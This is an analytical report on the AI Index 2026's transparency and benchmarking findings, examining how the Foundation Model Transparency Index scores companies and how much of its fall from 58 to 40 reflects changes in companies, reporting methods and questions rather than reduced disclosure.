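# Falling model transparency and saturating benchmarks in the AI Index 2026

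## What did the 2026 AI Index say about transparency and testing?

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026. Its nine chapters cover subjects including chip supply, medicine and public opinion, and several contain findings about how much outsiders can know about AI models. Companies now disclose less about the models they build. Standard tests are becoming less useful for comparing models because the best models score close to the maximum. When outsiders test a model, they sometimes get a lower score than its developer published. People outside the company depend on the developer's disclosures and on test results to learn what a model can do and what went into it, so they have few other sources when both become less informative.

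A small staff led by editor-in-chief Sha Sajadieh produces the AI Index. A steering committee of academics and industry figures, co-chaired by the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, guides it. The idea came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, another Stanford project. The series began in 2017, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's own summary of the new edition.

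Most of the data in the AI Index come from outside Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes it. On the landing page for *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), Stanford HAI writes that the report "tracks, collates, distills, and visualizes" data about AI. The full text, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), credits seven organisations with supplying data, including GitHub, LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models. The AI Index team also does some work of its own, such as rescaling benchmark scores so that 100% means human performance. But the reliability of a figure in the report usually depends on how the original source produced it.

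### Terms used in the findings

A foundation model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can use for many purposes. During training, a program processes a huge collection of text, images or other material (the training data) and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. According to Stanford HAI, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, and leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days.

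Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Unlike the other quantities, it can often be estimated by outsiders when the company doesn't disclose it. Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or by counting arithmetic operations based on the model's design and data. If neither method is possible, it infers compute by comparing the model's benchmark performance with that of models whose compute it knows. These estimates allow the AI Index to show compute still rising even as it records fewer parameter counts and dataset sizes for leading models.

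A model's parameters are also called weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private, so open weights alone don't make a model fully open. In 2025, the most common way to release a model was through an API, a service that lets customers' software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Of the 102 notable models the AI Index counts for that year, 47 were released through an API, and only four came with open-source training code.

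A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults for a model to fix. The Arena, by contrast, has no answer key. A visitor enters a request, sees two anonymous answers from different models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

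Only the differences between such ratings are meaningful. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the AI Index's second chapter, lists the leaders as of March 2026 as Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. Under the usual chess formula, a model that is *d* points ahead wins a vote with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), ignoring ties. The 22-point gap between first and fourth place therefore gives Anthropic only about a 53% chance of winning a vote against OpenAI.

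The chapter also states Arena gaps as percentages, which mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. It puts the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one by dividing a 39-point lead by the Chinese model's 1,464 points. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point lead is more meaningful as a win rate, which the formula puts at about 56%.

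### The findings and where they appear

The co-chairs write in their opening message that benchmarks are saturating, leading labs are disclosing less, and "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report". None of these points is among the report's fifteen top takeaways. The closest is the sixth, which concerns patchy reporting on safety and other "responsible AI" benchmarks. Lynch's list of twelve points for HAI's website does give disclosure its own heading, "Power and Opacity".

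| Finding | Place in the AI Index | Underlying evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 | Chapter 3, overview and highlights | The Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| The most capable models are the least transparent, or among the least | Chapter 1, overview and highlights; chapter 2, on benchmarking | Mainly Epoch AI's database of notable models |
| Benchmarks are saturating | Co-chairs' message; chapter 2, highlights and text | Model scores on public benchmarks |
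| Independent tests sometimes come out lower than developers' figures | Co-chairs' message; chapter 2, on benchmarking | Individual cases from outside testers |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores developers each year from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose, with one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria. *Responsible AI* (2026), the third chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and says that AI companies "grew less transparent this year". The largest gaps in disclosure are in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

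Those gaps already existed when the first FMTI appeared. Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023) quoted Kevin Klyman, one of the index's creators, as saying that no developer released information about the real-world impact of its systems. Klyman also said that companies were least open about what goes into building a model. The 2025 result was already months old by April. The FMTI team had published it on 9 December 2025, when Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced it, so "this year" in the AI Index means 2025. The lower average does not necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive in twelve months, because an average can also fall when an index covers different companies or its questions get harder.

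The AI Index 2026 says in chapter 1 that the most capable models "are now the least transparent", but in chapter 2 that they are "now among the least transparent". The second claim is easier to defend, since a single weak and secretive model would be enough to disprove the first. The evidence in chapter 1 is narrower than either claim. Several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came out without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. This evidence uses resource intensity as a proxy for capability, which is a different thing, though the two usually go together.

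The chapter's other evidence is a count of notable models without published training code, which changed after the report's release. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* (2026), published around the time of the release, gives the count for 2025 as 80 of 95 models (84%). A later copy of the AI Index gives it as 81 of 102 (79%), based on a snapshot of Epoch AI's database taken on 22 April, nine days after publication. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, including older ones, so a revision of this size is unsurprising, but it shows how much the share depends on which models the group has entered so far. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. The editors warn that the result is not a census.

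A benchmark saturates when leading models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Chapter 2 gives two speeds for this. Its highlights describe tests that should have stayed hard for years saturating within months, while the text a few pages later describes harder tests staying useful for "only a few years". Its main example of rapid progress is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions meant to be difficult for AI, on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. A gain of that size shortens a test's remaining life but does not yet make the test useless, and the chapter somewhat conflates the two.

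Besides saturation, the chapter criticizes benchmarks for faulty questions, contamination (test questions appearing in the training data) and developers' tuning of models to a particular leaderboard.

The finding on independent tests has the least text behind it. In chapter 2 it takes up half a sentence, which states that outside evaluators "have documented cases" of models doing worse than their developers reported. The chapter does not give the number of cases or the size of the typical gap. Just before this passage is a link to an April 2025 TechCrunch story about OpenAI's o3 model, which scored lower on a benchmark than the company had first implied. The passage supports the claim that such discrepancies happen, but not that developers' figures are generally inflated, so the co-chairs' "not always" is suitably cautious.

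The AI Index 2026 says that growing opacity and nonstandard prompting make comparisons between models unreliable. If two companies give their models different instructions and neither describes them fully, a reader cannot tell whether a three-point gap in scores reflects the models or the instructions. Chapter 3 adds that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for areas such as safety and fairness.

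### US federal policy

US federal policy has left disclosure largely up to companies. The AI Index's eighth chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), reports that federal policy "shifted toward deregulation" in 2025, while state legislatures passed a record number of bills on AI. According to its timeline, an executive order rescinded earlier federal directives on AI in January, and the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill in July. In September, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of large models to disclose safety protocols and incident reports. In December, another executive order set out to curb state AI laws.

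The editors come close to commenting on federal disclosure rules in one entry, about a report that California's governor commissioned. The report, published in June 2025, proposed frameworks for safety, transparency and whistleblowers. The editors say it might serve as a national blueprint "in the absence of federal law".

That phrase and the one about deregulation describe a direction and a gap, but they don't establish that federal transparency requirements are nearly absent. That claim may well be right, but the evidence for it would have to come from statutes and regulations, not the AI Index. The same chronology shows the European Union moving in the opposite direction. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models there have had obligations that include transparency disclosures.

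### Links between the AI Index and the FMTI

Both indexes come from Stanford. The FMTI is based at the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grew out of HAI. The index's creators also include researchers at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, and Stanford HAI called the creators "our team" when it announced the 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's page, features the law professor Daniel E. Ho, a senior fellow at HAI.

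Some of the same people worked on the AI Index and the FMTI. Nestor Maslej, a co-author of the FMTI, and Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead it, are affiliated researchers of the AI Index and contributed to chapter 3, where the FMTI result appears. Shayne Longpre, another FMTI author, contributed to chapter 1. This overlap is not improper, and people who built a measure are well placed to describe it. But it means that the AI Index repeats the FMTI's measurement of a fall from 58 to 40 and does not independently confirm it.

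The 2026 steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, and Yoav Shoham of Stanford and AI21 Labs, an Israeli model developer. The FMTI scored all three companies in 2025. None of the three men is listed as a contributor to chapter 3, though Shoham is listed for chapters 1 and 2. The staff also used ChatGPT and Claude, which are made by two of the companies the FMTI scored, to refine and copy-edit drafts.

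There is little sign that these company ties softened the findings on disclosure. Chapter 1 lists Anthropic and Google, along with OpenAI, among the developers that withhold basic facts about their largest models. The overlap with the FMTI team matters more for weighing the evidence, but it affects only the FMTI figure. Epoch AI's records of missing parameter counts and training code come from a different organisation and method, so they are separate evidence that developers withhold information. However, they cover far fewer kinds of disclosure than the FMTI's 100 criteria.

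## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score a company?

The average of 40 that the AI Index cites is the mean of thirteen company scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring process, which took about a year. The FMTI team wrote the criteria, picked companies, gathered information about one leading model per company, scored it, and then gave the companies a chance to respond.

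### The indicators

Each criterion, called an "indicator", has a name, a question, notes on what counts as an answer, and a sample answer. For the indicator on training hardware, the notes in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* require the type of chip and the number of chips, to one significant figure. A company that names the chip but not the number gets no point.

The 100 indicators fall into three groups:

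- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what went into the model. Twenty of these concern training data and nine concern computing. The other five cover training methods, code, cost and the organisation of the staff.
- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model's properties, who has access to it, what it can do, its risks and safeguards, and how the company released it.
- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers use after release, including usage figures, rules for users, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.

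The original 2023 list of questions drew on AI research and on social media, where consumer protection was more mature, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The team first revised the list in 2025, and its advisory board and outside researchers reviewed the result. Because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, the team made some questions easier to answer. For example, it now asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of every source. It made other questions stricter. To earn a point for a reproducible evaluation, for instance, a company must now publish the code and prompts.

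The capabilities indicator shows how much the wording matters. In earlier editions, a company earned the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Terms as broad as "text generation" were enough, though Wan and colleagues did not consider them useful. The 2025 version asks for "a list of capabilities that were specifically optimized for during post-training". In post-training, the developer adjusts a model for particular tasks and behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data.

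A company therefore no longer earns the point for saying its model is good at coding and mathematics unless it makes clear that it trained the model for those things. Seven of the thirteen companies met the new standard. The others tended to list strengths without saying whether they had aimed for them.

### Gathering the information

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to file a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells models to businesses. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time.

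The team then chose six of the other companies and compiled reports on them from public documents. It picked Anthropic and xAI for their technical position, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models and Mistral to represent Europe. It did not score the rest, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. (Wan and colleagues count ten such companies but name only nine.) One unscored company did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another was too busy to prepare a report. A company that declined to file could therefore get a low score or no score, depending on how important the team thought it was.

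For the six compiled reports, team members searched company websites, technical papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 separately searched the same kinds of sources, running up to ten web searches per indicator. The team and the agent ignored press reports because a company might not have confirmed their contents.

The agent was useful but unreliable. On average, for each company, it found relevant material for 13 indicators where the team had missed it, and missed material for eight where the team had found it. It did best on downstream subjects, where the information is scattered over many pages, and worst on upstream ones, which require close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so team members checked everything it found. None of the published scores came from the agent.

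The agent used an Anthropic model to search for companies' disclosures, including Anthropic's own, which could look like a conflict of interest. The published counts show no sign of favouritism. The agent found extra material on 13 indicators for Anthropic, the same as its average across the six companies.

Language is a more plausible source of error. A Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra round of searches on Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have missed information that English-language searches do not find.

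### Scoring and the companies' response

Scoring thirteen companies on 100 indicators takes 1,300 decisions. Two team members independently gave a 1 or a 0 for each, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Two people who each gave a point at random in 40% of cases would agree on 52% of them, so 89.4% is well above chance. It is also slightly higher than in the two earlier editions. The criteria are therefore clear enough for two members of the same team to apply them consistently, though outsiders might read them differently.

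Every company, including those that had not filed a report, then received its draft scores and had a week to make a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or changed their answers on 18.9 indicators, and Wan and colleagues put the resulting gain at 9.71 points.

That figure cannot be an average over all thirteen companies, because points are whole numbers and the thirteen would need to have gained 126.2 between them. Only a group of seven fits, with a total gain of 68 points, so the average probably covers the seven companies that filed reports. Those 68 points add 5.2 to the overall mean of 40.69. Anthropic and DeepSeek also took part in this stage, and any points they gained would be in addition to the 68.

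AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points. Without them, it would have scored 47, next to Anthropic, instead of 66, close behind Writer.

### The 2025 scores

| Company | Model scored | Who prepared the report | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | FMTI team | 46 |
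| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | FMTI team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | FMTI team | 14 |

These scores add up to 529, which gives the published mean of 40.69. Stanford CRFM rounds it to 41, while Stanford HAI and the AI Index give 40. One passage of the paper lists 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but those scores would lower the mean to 40.23. The scores given elsewhere in the paper, 46 and 31, produce the published mean. The paper also gives two different averages for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as a group, 30 and 25.3, and the first matches the scores in the table. The inconsistent numbers appear to come from a draft written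 before the scores were final.

The mean doesn't describe a typical company well. Only five of the thirteen companies scored above it, and the median company, OpenAI, scored 35. Without IBM, the mean would be about 36.

| Group | Indicators | Average points | Share of available points | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream | 34 | 9.2 | 27% | 0 and 34 |
| Model | 30 | 13.8 | 46% | 5 and 28 |
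| Downstream | 36 | 17.8 | 49% | 7 and 33 |

Wan and colleagues describe downstream as the most transparent group. It scores four points more than the model group, but it also has six more indicators, and the two groups earn almost the same share of their available points. The upstream group stands out for its low average, which would be lower still without IBM. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

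### What a point is worth

A point means that a company gave a sufficient answer, not that the answer is correct or that the company behaves well. A developer gets the point for disclosing its energy use whether its training run was efficient or wasteful. It can also earn the point on credits for outside researchers (free or subsidised use of a model) by disclosing that it gives none.

No company has scored higher than IBM, and its report helps show how far the scorers check companies' answers. IBM states that it trained its Granite 3.0 8B model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running those chips for the full 120 days would take about 2.2 million chip-hours, and at full use they would reach IBM's total in 45 days. There may be a simple explanation, such as long pauses or chips shared with other projects. The scorers' published justifications don't mention the mismatch,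 and IBM received the points for both duration and hardware.

IBM also used the 832,102 hours to calculate its figures for compute, energy, carbon and water, multiplying by fixed factors at each step. Each figure earned a separate point. The four figures are consistent with one another, but if the number of hours is wrong, all four are wrong.

The index weights every indicator equally, so publishing terms of use, which all thirteen companies do, counts as much as publishing the size of the training data, which five do. Equal weighting is hard to defend as a judgement of importance. It also implicitly gives more weight to topics with more indicators, so data acquisition, which has twelve, counts three times as much as capabilities, which has four.

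The broad order of companies doesn't seem to depend on weighting every indicator equally. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's average across 15 larger topics, counting each topic equally regardless of how many indicators it has. On that measure, Anthropic rises from 46 to 52 and Meta from 31 to 37. Amazon moves just ahead of Google, Meta passes DeepSeek, and xAI edges past Midjourney, with which it had tied. No other company changes place. This comparison tests only one alternative set of weights and leaves out a few small topics. A ranking based mainly on training data would still look very different, with Anthropic doing much worse.

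### Points for missing information

A company can earn some points for having nothing to disclose. IBM states that it did not train on data from customers' use of its products and that it acquired no new data made by people. The first statement earned it two points and the second earned it three, because the follow-up questions about notice to users, instructions to workers and pay did not apply.

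There is a case for this, since readers do learn what happened from a clear "none". But the scorers apparently accepted IBM's answer without checking it. One of IBM's four suppliers of licensed data is Scale, presumably the data-labelling company Scale AI, which the team's notes give as an example of a source of new human-made data. IBM's answer could still be true if Scale licensed an existing dataset to it. The scorers do not discuss this in their published justification.

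A developer can also earn a point for information it lacks if it explains what is missing and names the party it depends on. Wan and colleagues introduced this rule partly after talking to companies. A developer that rents its computers, for example, may depend on the cloud provider for figures on energy use, and the earlier criteria in effect penalised it when the provider did not share them. The team applies similar reasoning to contracts. IBM received the point on payments for licensed data although a contract prevented it from disclosing its terms with one supplier, Webhose. Anthropic did not receive the same point because it cited trade secrecy rather than a contract, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

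It is useful to know who holds the missing figure, and a company shouldn't lose points over something it cannot find out. But this means a company can get full points on a topic while disclosing very little about it. Wan and colleagues found that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM both disclosed that they lack this information from the businesses that run their models, yet Writer received all five points for usage data and IBM received four. Anthropic received three, although Wan and colleagues call it a leader in this area for publishing an analysis of a million conversations.

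On the indicator for data workers, a developer can score higher by admitting ignorance than by giving a partial answer. It earns the point if it discloses that it doesn't know how the workers who produced its data are treated. Anthropic described the protections it requires for such workers but not their pay, and did not receive the point.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Anthropic objected in its own report to the lack of partial credit. To earn the point for the indicator on basic model properties, a company must disclose the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic discloses the first two and withholds the rest as proprietary, so it scored zero, the same as a company that discloses none of them. It argued that the team should either award the point or split the indicator. The complaint has some merit, but splitting the indicator would let companies earn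 points for facts any user can see, such as that a chatbot accepts text.

The scorers can be strict about wording. IBM listed eight steps in its processing of training data and received the point. Anthropic described methods "including" deduplication (removing repeated material) and classification, but the scorers refused the point, partly because that word left open whether the list was complete.

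The scorers were less strict about which model an answer described. They scored IBM on Granite 3.3, but gave it points for compute, energy, carbon, water and training time based on figures for Granite 3.0 8B. Anthropic, by contrast, got no point for its training stages, partly because it was unclear whether its older descriptions applied to Claude 4. The scorers may have treated the Granite 3 models as one family, which could be reasonable, but they don't explain this in their justifications for IBM's points.

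### The effect of filing a report

The companies that filed their own reports average 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Filing lets a company release information that outsiders could not have found, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that decline to file may also be more secretive in general.

To separate the two explanations, they looked at six indicators on which a company can score only by making something public, such as its model weights or terms of use. Filing a report shouldn't help much on these. Companies that filed averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others averaged 3.5, about a quarter lower. On the full index, the others scored more than half lower. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that both explanations are partly right.

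Filling in the form probably helps a company's score too. In 2025 the team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. A company with the staff to fill in the form and correspond with the team for weeks afterwards has an advantage over one that discloses the same facts in scattered documents.

Wan and colleagues accept that a company's effort affects its score considerably. They also regard the index as a way to change what companies do, so encouraging that effort is partly the aim, since the reports are public. Their best example is how companies protect model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and others had found that 11 of 16 companies that signed commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about these protections by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, 8 of 13 companies disclosed theirs, and Wan and colleagues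 credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two groups of companies are different, so comparing the figures doesn't show how large the effect was.

Google's 41 and OpenAI's 35 are easier to compare with each other than with xAI's 14. Google and OpenAI answered the same form, but xAI filed nothing, which may account for part of the gap.

The team's ties to the industry are another reason to read the individual reports. Stanford CRFM and HAI have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. According to the paper, Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and the institutional ties did not affect the results. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all thirteen reports, so readers can compare the answers with the points instead of relying only on that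 assurance.

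## How much of the fall from 58 to 40 is a fall in disclosure?

Only about a third of the fall comes from companies that the FMTI team scored in both years. The rest comes from five companies leaving the index and four that disclose much less joining it. Even the fall among companies scored in both years is hard to interpret, because the team also rewrote most of its questions and got fewer companies to answer them.

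Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats the yearly averages as one series, in which transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". Wan and colleagues are more careful, writing that changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models may all have contributed to the lower average. They still conclude that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated".

### Scores in the three editions

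The three editions of the index came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Wan and colleagues give some companies' 2024 scores, and the rest can be calculated from the changes they report. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI21 Labs scored 25 in 2023 and gained 50 points the next year, so its 2024 score was 75. Meta's score fell 23 points from 2023 to 2025 and 29 points from 2024 to 2025, though one passage in the 2025 paper gives 23 points as the fall since 2024.

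| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Filed its own report in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
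| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

These nine companies are the only ones with scores in both 2024 and 2025. Their average fell 6.1 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. These averages and most of those below are this report's calculations from the published scores, not the FMTI team's figures.

A few companies have a large effect on the result. IBM and Writer gained 47 points between them. The other seven lost 102, of which Meta and Mistral lost 66. Without IBM and Writer, the average falls from 54.0 to 39.4. Without Meta and Mistral, it rises from 54.7 to 56.3. Neither change is a fair estimate of the trend, because both exclude companies based on their results.

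The smaller changes, of two to six points, may not mean much because they could depend on a handful of debatable judgements. The two scorers initially disagreed on 206 of 1,400 decisions in 2024, about 15 per company, and on about 11 per company in 2025.

The spread of scores clearly widened. The nine companies scored between 41 and 75 in 2024 and between 18 and 95 in 2025. IBM's 95 raises the 2025 average, so the median fell more than the average did, from 55 to 41.

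### Different companies

The 14 companies in the 2024 edition averaged 57.9, or 811 points in total. The nine that returned in 2025 had earned 498 of those points, and the five that did not return had earned the other 313, an average of 62.6. The four newcomers in 2025 (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5.

The returning companies averaged 55.3 in 2024, and the five companies that later left raised the overall average by 2.6 points to 57.9. In 2025 the returning companies averaged 49.2, and the newcomers lowered the overall average by 8.5 points to 40.7. The change of companies therefore accounts for 11.1 points of the 17.2-point fall, and the returning companies' lower scores account for the other 6.1.

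The developers that left the index after 2024 included that year's highest and lowest scorers. BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which the team scored jointly for their coding model StarCoder, had the highest score, 85, and earned every upstream point. Adept had the lowest, 33. Aleph Alpha, Microsoft and Stability AI also left. Microsoft declined to take part in 2025, and Stability AI did not reply.

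The newcomers' low scores don't show that they became more secretive, because the team had never scored them before. In 2024 the team asked xAI for a report but didn't receive one. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the team didn't approach DeepSeek or Alibaba, because it had no contacts among those companies' leaders. If the team had scored all three that year, the average would probably have been well below 58.

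The 2025 edition includes two of the most prominent developers of open-weight models, both of which the earlier edition left out. This makes 40 a better description of the industry in 2025 than 58 was of the industry in 2024, but it also makes the two numbers less comparable.

### Different ways of collecting information

In 2023 the team searched for public information about ten companies. In 2024 it asked 19 companies to file reports and scored only the 14 that did. In 2025 it scored seven companies that filed and six that did not.

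The 2024 average therefore covers only companies that volunteered. Under the same rule, the 2025 average would have covered only the seven companies that filed. They averaged 54.1, so the headline fall would have been 3.8 points instead of 17.2.

All seven had also filed in 2024, when they averaged 56.0, so the mean among companies that answered the team's questions in both years fell by only 1.9 points. This is the smallest estimate of the fall, and it is somewhat misleading because gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses at the other five. The median of the seven fell from 56 to 41.

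In filing for the 2024 edition, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. AI21 Labs' score for the same model, Jurassic-2, rose from 25 to 75, and about half of the 75 points came from information it had not published before.

The rise in 2024 therefore did give the public new information, but much of it happened because the team asked for the information. Bommasani and colleagues did not take the rise as a sign of a general change. They wrote that transparency had been declining for several years and that the decline was unlikely to reverse soon.

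If the six companies that did not file reports in 2025 had each gained 14.2 points by filing, the overall average would have been about 47 rather than 40. The true effect could be larger or smaller than this rough estimate, because the 14.2-point figure is from 2024 and is based on volunteers and the old questions.

The missing reports matter most for the upstream indicators. On 59% of them, only companies that filed their own reports earned a point in 2025. The share was 17% for model indicators and 22% for downstream indicators.

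### Refusing to file

The missing reports are partly a measurement problem, but they also reflect secrecy. A score is too low if the team overlooks something a company has published, but it is correct if the company has chosen not to release the information. Removing the whole effect of filing from the results would therefore remove some of the secrecy the index is supposed to measure.

The share of companies that agreed to file fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM, but that drop is also due in large part to which companies the team asked. Eleven of the companies it is known to have approached in 2025 had filed in 2024. Seven of them filed again, while Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI did not. None of the other companies it is known to have approached filed in 2025, including 01.AI, Cohere and xAI, which had not filed in 2024 either. The fairest figure for the decline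 in filing is therefore four of eleven.

Those four cases differ. Anthropic did not prepare its own report, but its staff corresponded extensively with the team about the report the team compiled. Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before. Anthropic's score fell by five points, while Mistral's fell by 37.

A refusal is weaker evidence than a lost disclosure, because a company may lack the staff to answer 100 questions. But a company that answered such a list in 2024 and did not in 2025 has become less forthcoming in at least one respect.

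### Different questions

Stanford CRFM said in the first edition that later editions would adjust the indicators. The second kept all 100, so the first big revision came in 2025. Of the 2025 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones, and nine are unchanged.

The revision pushed scores in both directions because it made several criteria stricter and others easier to meet. In the first two editions, the team had been "generally quite generous" and usually rounded up when a company had earned about half a point. The company Writer, which gained 11 points downstream, probably benefited from the new rule that gives companies points for explaining what information they lack.

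Average results by topic give some idea of how much the questions matter:

| Topic | Share of points, 2024 | Share of points, 2025 | Change in the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | 89% | 40% | Stricter wording, and a new question on overlap between training and test data |
| Compute | 51% | 26% | Largely the same, but nine questions instead of seven |
| Model behaviour policy | 69% | 67% | One of the four questions is unchanged |
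| Usage policy | 57% | 69% | Same focus, with some questions replaced |
| Model mitigations | 31% | 37% | Several questions rewritten, and a new one on theft of the model |
| Impact | 15% | 29% | One of the seven questions comes from the old list |

These figures cover every company in each edition, so they also reflect changes in which companies were included. Even so, companies are unlikely to have become half as open about capabilities and twice as open about impact in the same period.

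Capabilities had the largest fall of the six, but nearly all companies still publish test results, and 12 of the 13 earned the point for evaluating capabilities. Seven listed the capabilities they had trained for, two published what others would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. That makes 21 points out of 52, or 40%. The low score reflects serious gaps in what companies publish, but the old questions mostly didn't cover those gaps, so the fall comes mostly from the revision.

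The drop in compute scores is more likely to reflect a real decline in disclosure. If companies had kept earning 51% on the seven old questions and nothing on two additional ones, the average would have been about 40%, but it was 26%. Part of the difference comes from the departure of StarCoder's developers, who had earned every compute point, and from the newcomers' low scores. The nine returning companies averaged 30% in 2025, and only IBM and Writer scored above 22%.

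The FMTI team could have measured the effect of the revision by scoring the same reports against both the old and new indicators, but Wan and colleagues report no such test. They look at the nine unchanged indicators but give examples instead of a total, and nine indicators would be a narrow basis for judging a company.

### A range of estimates

The size of the fall depends on which companies the comparison includes:

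| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies scored (14 and 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The seven whose scores fell | 54.0 | 39.4 | −14.6 |
| The six scored in all three years | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All that filed reports that year (14 and 7) | 57.9 | 54.1 | −3.8 |
| The seven that filed in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

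None of these figures isolates the change in disclosure. Every row compares answers to the old questions with answers to the new ones, and nobody knows whether the new list is harder overall. The effects of the choice of companies and of how the team gathered information also overlap, because the four newcomers scored low and none of them filed a report. Subtracting both effects would count some of the same points twice.

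Mistral's score, for example, fell 37 points between the two editions. Over the same period, the company stopped filing, its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, and the questions changed. The published scores don't show how much of the drop each change caused.

The choice of model also complicates the comparison for other companies. In 2024 the team scored OpenAI on GPT-4 and Meta on Llama 2, both of which it had already scored in 2023. In 2025 it scored their flagships at the time, o3 and Llama 4. Companies may be more willing to disclose information about a model they are about to replace, so some of the fall could come from scoring newer models in 2025.

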